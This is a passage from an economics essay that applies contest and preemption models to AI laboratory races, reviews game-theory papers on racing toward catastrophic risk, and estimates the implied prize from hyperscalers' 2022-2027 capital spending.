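The timing changes if a second firm, B, can build the same technology. If A plans to move when the cost is 12.5, B can move slightly earlier and take almost the whole profit of 87.5. A then has a reason to move earlier still, and each firm keeps trying to move before the other until the cost is 100, when the winner makes no profit. That happens about six years (ln(8)/0.35) before a lone firm would have acted.

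When the racing firm moves, the lone firm's plan would have been worth $65 billion, which is its $87.5 billion profit discounted for a wait of almost six years. Competition reduces that value to zero. Only one firm has spent anything, so counting only duplicated research would show no waste. The dissipation rate is still 1 because the winner has paid the full value of the prize for something that would later have cost an eighth as much.

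The faster costs fall, the more value firms can destroy by rushing. At the moment a racing firm moves, the lone firm's plan would be worth $25 billion if costs fell by 5 percent a year instead of 35, and $77 billion if they fell by 70 percent a year.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that firms race less intensely if the second firm also gets something. Suppose a follower's position is worth 30. Neither firm then wants to go first until going first is also worth at least 30, which happens when the cost has fallen to 70, about a year later than in the example. Each firm keeps 30. They also found that if the first mover's advantage is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt the technology together much later.

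Preemption seems to describe part of the AI race well, since cheaper computing and better algorithms keep reducing the cost of a given level of capability. A laboratory that pays for a huge training run today knows that a similar model will cost far less in a few years. But unlike in the example, the fall in costs depends partly on what the laboratories do. Their own research produces some of the improvement, and their demand for chips encourages manufacturers to develop better ones. If every laboratory waited, costs would fall more slowly, so waiting would save less than the example implies.

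The value of going first also depends on whether the first mover can keep the prize. If a rival can build the same thing six years later for an eighth of the cost and take half the customers, going first is worth less and firms will wait longer before building.

### Outlasting a rival

In a **war of attrition**, firms keep paying to stay in the contest, and the last one left gets the prize. It works like an all-pay auction in which the winner pays only as much as the loser did. Two AI companies might be in one if both sold their services below cost, each hoping the other would leave the market.

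Suppose the survivor gets $100 billion and each company loses $10 billion a year until one of them quits. Staying for another year is worth the money only if the rival has about a 10 percent chance of quitting in that year. In the symmetric equilibrium (ignoring discounting), each company quits at random at that rate, so the contest lasts five years on average and the companies' combined losses average $100 billion, the full value of the prize. In about one case in seven, their combined losses exceed $200 billion.

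Other equilibria waste nothing. If both companies expect B to quit first, B should leave at once, and A gets the prize without spending anything on the contest. A company might therefore raise far more money than it will soon need, partly to convince its rivals that it can outlast them. If both companies do this, neither gains an advantage and the contest may last longer.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar waiting problem when each firm wants its rival to stop dangerous research first. In the commercial version, the companies have already built their products and are paying to stay in the market, so that version fits price cutting between established AI services better than a race to invent something new.

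## What if winning the race could harm every contestant?

In the races described so far, a contestant could lose its money or an existing business. A race to build transformative AI might also end in a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone, including the winner. A fixed chance of disaster would only lower the expected value of the prize, and risk-neutral rivals would spend proportionally less. But several models of AI races assume that hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Rivals then give up safety as well as money, and each ignores the harm its haste does to the others.

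### Bidding with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) started this line of work. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

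A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and every team chooses the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

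s = μ / (e · n)

With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. The losers get nothing when e is 1, so the five teams together can expect only 40 percent of the prize. The risk of disaster dissipates the other 60 percent, even though the teams spend nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

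| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to cut safety, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Less enmity between teams makes disaster less likely. With two teams and public capabilities, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent.

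More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Dividing a fixed budget between speed and safety

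The teams in that model give up safety to gain speed, but they have no budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn give each firm limited resources to divide between safety and speed. Resources spent on safety make a catastrophe less likely but slow the firm down, so a rival is more likely to reach AGI first.

They then ask what happens when the same resources are split among more firms. Dividing an industry's 1,000 researchers among six firms instead of two doesn't add any researchers. But each firm puts a larger share of its people on speed, so the industry has more people working on speed and fewer on safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

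When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. If there are few firms and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the winner can expect 80 − 40 = 40. If there are many and the chance is 40 percent, the winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that lets a rival win can then expect −80, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm still races because winning is 60 better than letting a rival win.

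Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that stays out is still exposed to the catastrophe, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They might also support regulation that binds everyone, since it would reduce the pressure on their own firms to cut back on safety.

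The critical number of firms also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but with more firms than that it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also suggest that a public AI project that puts safety first could lead private firms to be more cautious.

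### The price of a month's delay

Gan quantifies the pressure to hurry. In this model, each laboratory must pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A higher share shortens the dangerous period but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any laboratory eliminates the potential gains of all of them.

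Gan awards the prize by a logit rule, under which a laboratory's chance of winning depends on how many months apart the laboratories arrive, rather than on the ratio of their spending as in Tullock's formula. With Gan's numbers, each year of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time. If every laboratory arrived a month earlier, their odds would stay the same.

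Racing laboratories stop speeding up when:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Two of these symbols had other meanings earlier, so all of them need defining:

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard would fall if every laboratory took one month longer. (Hazard here is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For small changes in a low risk, it is close to a change in probability.)
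- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds, and is 0.075.
- π is the prize's share of what the laboratories together stand to gain, and is one half. They keep the other half whoever wins.

If three laboratories are level, gaining a one-month lead raises one laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, a relative increase of 5 percent. The prize is half of what the laboratory stands to gain, so the lead is worth 2.5 percent of that total. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent.

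On the other side, a laboratory that speeds up alone adds only V/3 to the hazard, because it produces a third of the industry's danger. It counts the damage to its own prospects but not the equal damage to each of its two rivals, so it keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 percent, which makes V about 8.3 percent.

Now suppose a common rule sets one speed for all three laboratories. None gains on the others, so arriving a month sooner gains them only the 0.25 percent from discounting, which they weigh against the whole of V. They would keep slowing down until another month cut the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

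| | Hazard cut needed to justify another month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

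If three laboratories stand to gain $100 billion when the period ends, they can expect about $24 billion of it in today's money if they race. Under the common rule they can expect about $79 billion, even though they wait more than four years longer. The $55 billion difference is a form of rent dissipation that wouldn't appear in any company's accounts.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that result. Discounting and indifference to rivals' losses account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, so κ had to be large enough to supply the rest. The contest's large share of the effect is therefore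 partly a result of how Gan chose κ.

The share attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the harm it does and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for 39 percent of the reduction. When the scenario starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. When the starting chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ can produce the assumed racing speed.

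The model better supports a comparison between remedies. If one of the three laboratories alone slows to the common-rule speed, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Raising every laboratory's safety budget from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance only to about 54 percent, because the laboratories respond to the lower risk by racing faster.

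Open publication does much better. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them equally, so a laboratory that adds to the danger gets only a matching share of the benefit. Gan proves that their combined research then falls to the level a common rule would set.

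Real publication falls short of this. A laboratory that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, and it may keep some findings to itself. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can also read what it publishes. Sharing can also hurt firms commercially. In Doraszelski's patent race, firms that could copy each other freely did too little research for their own good. That restraint is welcome in Gan's model because research is dangerous, but a laboratory's investors might disagree.

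### How far would two firms go before stopping?

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so the possibility that a rival will stop too gives them a reason to stop that Gan's laboratories don't have.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, and it ends when both have stopped. The firms then keep earning money from what they have built. A firm level with its rival gains from continuing as long as its profit would grow faster than the hazard rate.

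If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is an upper and a lower limit on how far they go. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

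One of their examples shows how much rivalry matters. In it, two firms divide a market according to how advanced their technology is, and both advance one level a year. Apart from any customers it takes from its rival, a firm's progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, continuously compounded. The hazard rate for disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half with each level. If the firms always shared the market equally, they would stop after one level, with a 22 percent chance of disaster along the way.

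If a better product also wins customers, a firm that is tied with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 80 percent a year. The lower limit is then about 1.9 levels and the upper limit about 3.5, so the chance of disaster is between 44 and 78 percent. Because the firms can see each other, they don't race forever, but they still go much further than they would if they weren't competing for customers.

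Slow detection can remove the limit altogether. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps advancing and endangering both. If the rival would take long enough to notice, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where racing is extremely dangerous, this happens only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If detection is fast enough, firms always stop eventually, and they overshoot by less as detection gets faster.

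Trust matters because a firm might suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Better monitoring can then do harm. In the same dangerous example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If detecting that a rival has stopped takes three years on average, the firms can still stop together, because waiting to check is too dangerous. If it takes one year, each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

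### Slowing down without stopping

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can pause and restart. They assume that safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up.

Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year, and a rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at 5 percent and they face no danger. The outcome depends on the hazard rate they would face by getting ahead of safety:

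- Below 5 percent a year, the danger isn't worth the lost growth, and firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both would prefer to keep pace with safety, and they can do so if each expects the other to. But if each expects the other to race, both will race.
- Above 10 percent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

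Faster safety research makes cooperation easier in this model because a firm gains less by getting ahead of safety research. But if the hazard rises steadily with the firms' lead over safety, an equilibrium with racing can still exist even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a new capability stays hidden inside a firm for some time before it is deployed, a firm that has agreed to go slowly can race in private and build a lead before its rival reacts. If the discount rate in the example is 12 percent a year and the hazard rate is 6 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that cooperation can survive a delay of up to about three years. If the hazard rate is 5.1 percent, the limit is only about three months.

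AI companies usually keep models private for months rather than years. In this example, secrecy that short would prevent cooperation only when the danger is barely great enough to justify slowing down. But AI develops faster than the race in this example. If everything in it happened ten times as fast, the three-year limit would be less than four months, and ordinary delays before a model's release could be long enough to prevent cooperation. An outside evaluator who tracks a company's internal models could shorten the period of secrecy.

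### Can a greater danger speed the race up?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion using a preemption game in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 10, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is an 80 percent chance that the AGI is safe. If it isn't, each player loses 200. When the prize is worth X, the expected payoffs are:

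first to deploy = 0.8X − 0.2 · 200 − 10

second = −0.2 · 200

Both lines include the same expected loss of 40, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever 0.8X is more than 10, so a player deploys once the prize, X, is worth more than 12.5. That threshold would be the same if the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000.

Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth at least 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect a net loss. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth 112.5. If a catastrophe would do more damage, players still start deploying at the same prize value, but more of their deployments have a negative expected value.

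A greater danger makes the players deploy sooner only if each believes it is the safer of the two. Suppose deployment costs 10, and each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, going first seems to reduce the expected loss by 5, and a player deploys when the prize is worth 6.25. If the loss would be 200, going first seems to save 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so a player would deploy even for a prize worth nothing. Both players will hurry, even though they can't both be right about being safer.

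The cancellation in Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that a player who holds back is sure its rival will deploy now, at the same level of risk. If holding back meant that nobody deployed for another year, the expected loss of 40 would appear in only one of the two lines, and a larger catastrophe would be a reason to wait. The extra year would also allow more safety research.

Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, restraint can be stable if the expected harm from an AGI that pursues the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first. Even so, the RAND researchers thought that incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

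Tan suggests making the first player share the prize. In the example, the players would wait as long as the planner if the loser were guaranteed 44 percent of it. They would also wait that long if whoever deployed an unsafe AGI had to pay a penalty of 400, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, so penalties would work better for smaller disasters.

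### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreements come from what each model holds fixed.

| Model | Resources | Source of the danger | What rivals can respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Random capability, no budget | The winner's safety level | Nothing, since each team chooses once |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | A fixed industry total to divide | How firms split resources between speed and safety | Nothing, since each firm chooses once |
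| Gan | Each laboratory has its own computing power | Every laboratory's research | Nothing, since each laboratory keeps to one speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | Development is free but has a top speed | The leading firm's technology | Each other's progress or stopping, sometimes after a delay |
| Tan | A fixed cost of deployment | Whichever AGI comes first | A rival who is about to deploy |

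To model an added competitor, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, as when researchers leave a large laboratory to start their own. In Gan's model, the new competitor brings its own computing power, as when a rich company enters from another industry. But in the main version of Gan's model, the total danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories, so each laboratory produces a smaller share of the danger when there are more of them, and has less reason to be careful.

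Gan also considers the case where every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Another month of delay is then justified if it cuts the hazard by at least 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three and 7.5 percent with five. So each laboratory may slow down a little as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, because more laboratories are producing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the leading firm's technology is dangerous, so a firm that stays well behind adds no danger of its own, though it may push the leader to go faster.

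The papers also seem to disagree about whether voluntary restraint can last. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep to a slower pace without outside enforcement if the danger is great enough. If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms speeds up, the other can punish it by racing too, which Gan's model doesn't allow. Gan acknowledges that letting laboratories respond to each other's leads could change the results. Real laboratories can respond, so Gan probably understates what voluntary restraint could achieve. But Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, and agreements of this kind are usually harder to maintain among nine.

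Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and mostly helpful in the later ones, but the kind of information differs. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong everyone is and can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can reward it by slowing down too. A public ranking of AI models by capability could therefore make a race more dangerous, while inspections that show how fast each laboratory is moving could make it safer.

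None of these models is designed to predict how much money a race would consume. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams spend nothing, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. In Gan's model, the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever speed they choose, and under a common rule they use almost all of it to serve customers or do safety research. The rule would make the race slower and safer, but the laboratories would buy just as many chips.

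## How much is being spent on AI, and how large a prize would that imply?

The five hyperscalers expect to put about $795 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, five times as much as in 2022. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. If the companies are in a contest, their spending gives only a very loose estimate of the prize they expect, because many different prizes could lead to the same spending and a company can't spend money it can't raise.

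### What the hyperscalers spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collected the companies' figures from filings and earnings releases. The table adds the forecasts that four of the companies gave with their third-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled these forecasts in October. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, forecast in October | 2027, estimate |
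|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 200 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 140 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June figure) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 795 | 1,090 |

The table uses the midpoint where a company gave a range. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover years ending in June, but its October forecast covers the calendar year, which makes its 2026 increase look steeper than it was.

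Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by about half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX, which also has an AI laboratory, and finds that the six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year.

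The 2027 column is much less certain. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from signed contracts, leases and revenue forecasts, and no company had published its own figure. In October, Amazon said only that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Financial analysts expect a slightly higher total. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports S&P Global forecasts of $790 billion for technology infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

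Some of this money isn't spent on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Subtracting the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom, roughly corrects for this and leaves about $640 billion for 2026.

The total also leaves out xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, which Wachter and Wachter estimate spent another $38 billion in 2025. It excludes researchers' salaries, which don't count as capital expenditure, and most of the cost of buildings that somebody else pays for. For example, Fitzgerald describes data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is providing 20 percent of the money and will start paying rent on the data centres in 2028 and 2029.

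The table also omits OpenAI and Anthropic. They have rented most of their computing from companies in the table, so adding their rental bills to the total would count the same chips twice. Double counting will become harder to avoid, because Anthropic has told investors that it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure.

### Three comparisons with GDP

People often express AI spending as a percentage of GDP, but they use the phrase for at least three different things.

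One measure of AI spending is the hyperscalers' worldwide capital expenditure divided by US GDP. Wachter and Wachter put this at 0.6 percent in 2022, 1.2 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026, compared with about 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The October forecasts raise the 2026 figure to about 2.5 percent. The ratio indicates scale, but it isn't strictly a share of the American economy, since the companies also build data centres abroad.

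Klein takes another measure from the national accounts, adding up what businesses invest inside the United States in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. In the third quarter of 2026 this also came to 2.5 percent of GDP, but the match is a coincidence, because the figure leaves out foreign data centres and includes every office computer in the country. Klein's measure averaged 1.3 percent of GDP from 2009 to 2024, so the boom has added about 1.2 percentage points, or nearly $400 billion a year.

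Neither percentage measures how much AI investment adds to economic growth. The United States imports much of the equipment, and GDP doesn't include imports. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, cites estimates that AI investment added roughly one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite a lower figure, about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the fourth quarter, or less than half a percentage point.

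The third measure is the cost of training a single model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive used 1 percent of GDP as the upper limit on what anybody would spend on one training run. For the United States in 2026, that would be about $315 billion. The hyperscalers are spending two and a half times as much, but on equipment that will train many models and serve customers for years, so they haven't exceeded Cotra's limit for a single run.

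Suppose a laboratory trains a model for three months in a data centre that cost $40 billion and lasts five years. The run uses a twentieth of the data centre's life, so it costs about $2 billion plus electricity and staff. That is less than 0.01 percent of GDP. Now suppose a laboratory could spend three months training one model on everything the five hyperscalers bought from 2022 to 2026, which cost about $1.7 trillion. By the same arithmetic, the run would cost about $85 billion, still about a quarter of Cotra's ceiling.

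The race can be expensive even if each training run costs little, because several laboratories each train many models. The dissipation rate depends on their total spending over the whole race, which may last many years.

### Working backwards to the prize

That number doesn't exist yet, so any calculation has to assume one. The illustration here uses $4 trillion, which is about what the five hyperscalers would spend from 2024 to 2028 if the 2027 estimate is right and their spending grows as fast in 2028 as in 2027. Treating all of it as spending on a single contest is a large simplification.

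In a Tullock contest between n equal rivals, total spending is the prize times r(n − 1)/n. Turning the formula round gives:

prize = total spending · n / (r(n − 1))

With five rivals and r = 1, total spending of $4 trillion implies a prize of $4 trillion × 5/4, or $5 trillion. Each company spends $800 billion for a one in five chance of winning, which is worth $1 trillion, so each expects a profit of $200 billion.

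A prize of $5 trillion is large but not absurd. At an interest rate of 10 percent, it is worth the same as $500 billion a year forever in profit above an ordinary return on capital. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's revenue is running at about $500 billion a year. The winner's extra profit would therefore have to be about as large as Alphabet's current revenue.

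The number of rivals makes only a moderate difference. The same $4 trillion would imply a prize of $8 trillion if two companies were competing and $4.5 trillion if nine were. The contest's decisiveness, r, matters more. If r were 0.5, spending of $4 trillion by five rivals would imply a prize of $10 trillion.

Some people expect transformative AI to be worth far more than this. If the prize is $50 trillion, which at the same interest rate means $5 trillion a year or about a sixth of American GDP, then $4 trillion of spending dissipates only 8 percent of it. With r = 1, five rivals would spend $40 trillion in total. An r of 0.1 would explain the gap, but it would also mean that a company that spent twice as much as its only rival would win just 52 percent of the time, which would make it hard to explain why companies are building so many data centres.

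A more natural explanation is that the companies aren't sure the prize exists. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that one of them will get $50 trillion and a 90 percent chance that nobody will get anything. If they are risk neutral, they will treat this as a prize of $5 trillion and spend $4 trillion. Writing p for the chance that there is a prize at all:

total spending = p · V · r(n − 1)/n

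Only the product of p, V and r affects the total. Anyone who sees the total and knows the number of rivals has one equation with three unknowns, and all these combinations fit it:

| Prize (V) | Chance that there is a prize (p) | Decisiveness (r) | Total spending by five equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | 100% | 1.25 | $4 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 100% | 1 | $4 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 100% | 0.5 | $4 trillion |
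| $50 trillion | 10% | 1 | $4 trillion |
| $50 trillion | 20% | 0.5 | $4 trillion |
| $50 trillion | 100% | 0.1 | $4 trillion |

So heavy spending doesn't show that AI companies expect to build something that transforms the economy, since they might instead be fairly confident of a very profitable software business. And even if the prize is enormous, the 8 percent figure doesn't show that the companies are holding back irrationally.

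Share prices can rule out some of the combinations. Klein puts the combined market value of the five hyperscalers and SpaceX at $13.6 trillion, including all their existing businesses. In the last row of the table, the five companies would together expect to keep $46 trillion after their spending, so investors clearly don't accept that row's assumptions. (They might believe in the prize but expect OpenAI, Anthropic or a government to end up with it.) In the other rows, the companies' expected gain is between zero and $6 trillion. Share prices don't help much in choosing among those rows, because nobody knows how much of the $13.6 trillion comes from AI.

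Part of the spending would happen without any race, because customers pay to use the data centres. If ordinary cloud revenue justified half of the $4 trillion, only $2 trillion would count as contest spending, and the implied prize would fall to $2.5 trillion.

The companies may also be spending to avoid a loss. If each loser would lose $1 trillion of existing business, a prize of $4 trillion gives each company a stake of $5 trillion, and total spending is the same as for a $5 trillion prize with no such losses. Alphabet has reason to worry about losing existing business. Chittum reports that its search revenue growth slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, and that some investors fear AI is eating into the business.

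### When lenders set the total

All of this assumes each company can spend as much as it likes. But no company can raise $10 trillion, however good its chances of winning, and a limit on funding greatly changes the calculation.

Suppose two equal firms are in an all-pay auction for a prize of $50 trillion, but neither can raise more than $1 trillion. If both spend the full $1 trillion, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize and an expected profit of $24 trillion. A firm that spent less would lose, so both spend everything they can raise. Together they spend $2 trillion, or 4 percent of the prize.

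Total spending would still be $2 trillion if the prize were $5 trillion or $500 trillion, because lenders and shareholders limit what the firms can spend. The prize affects the total only if it is worth less than $2 trillion. If lenders and shareholders doubled the limit, spending would double even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

A spending limit has much the same effect when luck helps decide the winner. In a lottery for $50 trillion, two firms without limits would spend $12.5 trillion each, so if each were limited to $1 trillion, both would again spend the full amount.

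This makes the earlier estimate a minimum. If five equal companies each spend $800 billion because they can't raise any more, the prize in the lottery could be $5 trillion or more.

#### A cap can raise spending

In these examples, a limit on each contestant's spending reduces the total. But Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a cap can increase total spending when the contestants are unequal.

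In the earlier all-pay auction, winning is worth 100 to firm A and 50 to firm B, and discouragement keeps average total spending down to 37.5. Now suppose neither firm may spend more than 24. If both spend 24, each wins half the time. B's half chance of winning is worth 25, so it expects a profit of 1 and has no reason to drop out. A would like to outbid B but isn't allowed to. The cap therefore raises total spending from 37.5 to 48.

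| Cap on each firm | Expected total spending |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5 |
| 30 | 37.5 |
| 24 | 48 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 30 |

The cap of 24 hurts A, whose expected profit falls from 50 to 26. It helps B only slightly, because B now has to spend almost as much as its better odds are worth. A cap between 25 and 50 changes how the firms bid but not their average total spending, while a cap below 18.75 reduces that total.

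A government that limited the computing power each AI company could buy might therefore increase total spending, if the limit mainly held back a leader that had been discouraging its rivals from spending. The limit would have this effect only within a certain range. In an all-pay auction, a strict limit would reduce total spending whichever company was ahead.

#### Unequal limits

Lenders don't offer every firm the same amount. If one firm in the earlier all-pay auction for $50 trillion can raise $1 trillion and the other only $500 billion, the richer firm can win for certain by spending just over $500 billion. Its rival therefore stays out 99 percent of the time, and expected total spending falls from $2 trillion to $500 billion, the most the poorer firm can raise.

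In the lottery, by contrast, the poorer firm would still have a one-in-three chance of winning a huge prize, so both firms would spend all they had, for a total of $1.5 trillion.

### Which limits bind in 2026?

In the five-company lottery with a spending limit of $800 billion each, a company certain that the prize was worth $50 trillion would get an expected return of $10 from one more dollar of spending. To raise that money, it should be willing to borrow at almost any interest rate, sell shares and cut everything else it does. How hard the hyperscalers are straining to find money is therefore indirect evidence about the size of the prize they expect.

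#### Cash

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

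Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $168 billion of cash over the year, 29 percent more than the year before, but it spent $42 billion more than came in. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121 percent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter.

These companies are spending more than their own cash would allow, so their cash can't be setting the limit. But they now depend on outside funding to spend more, which they didn't two years ago.

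#### Debt and shares

So far, outsiders have been willing to lend. The BIS reports that AI companies have sold record amounts of bonds and that private credit funds have helped pay for data centres. Over the same period, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments shrank in the major economies. If lenders had been close to their limit, they would probably have charged more.

Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, together more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall in its free cash flow. It bought back none of its own shares, though it had bought some back a year earlier. According to Gerut, Meta plans to move money from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI and to create a new class of shares.

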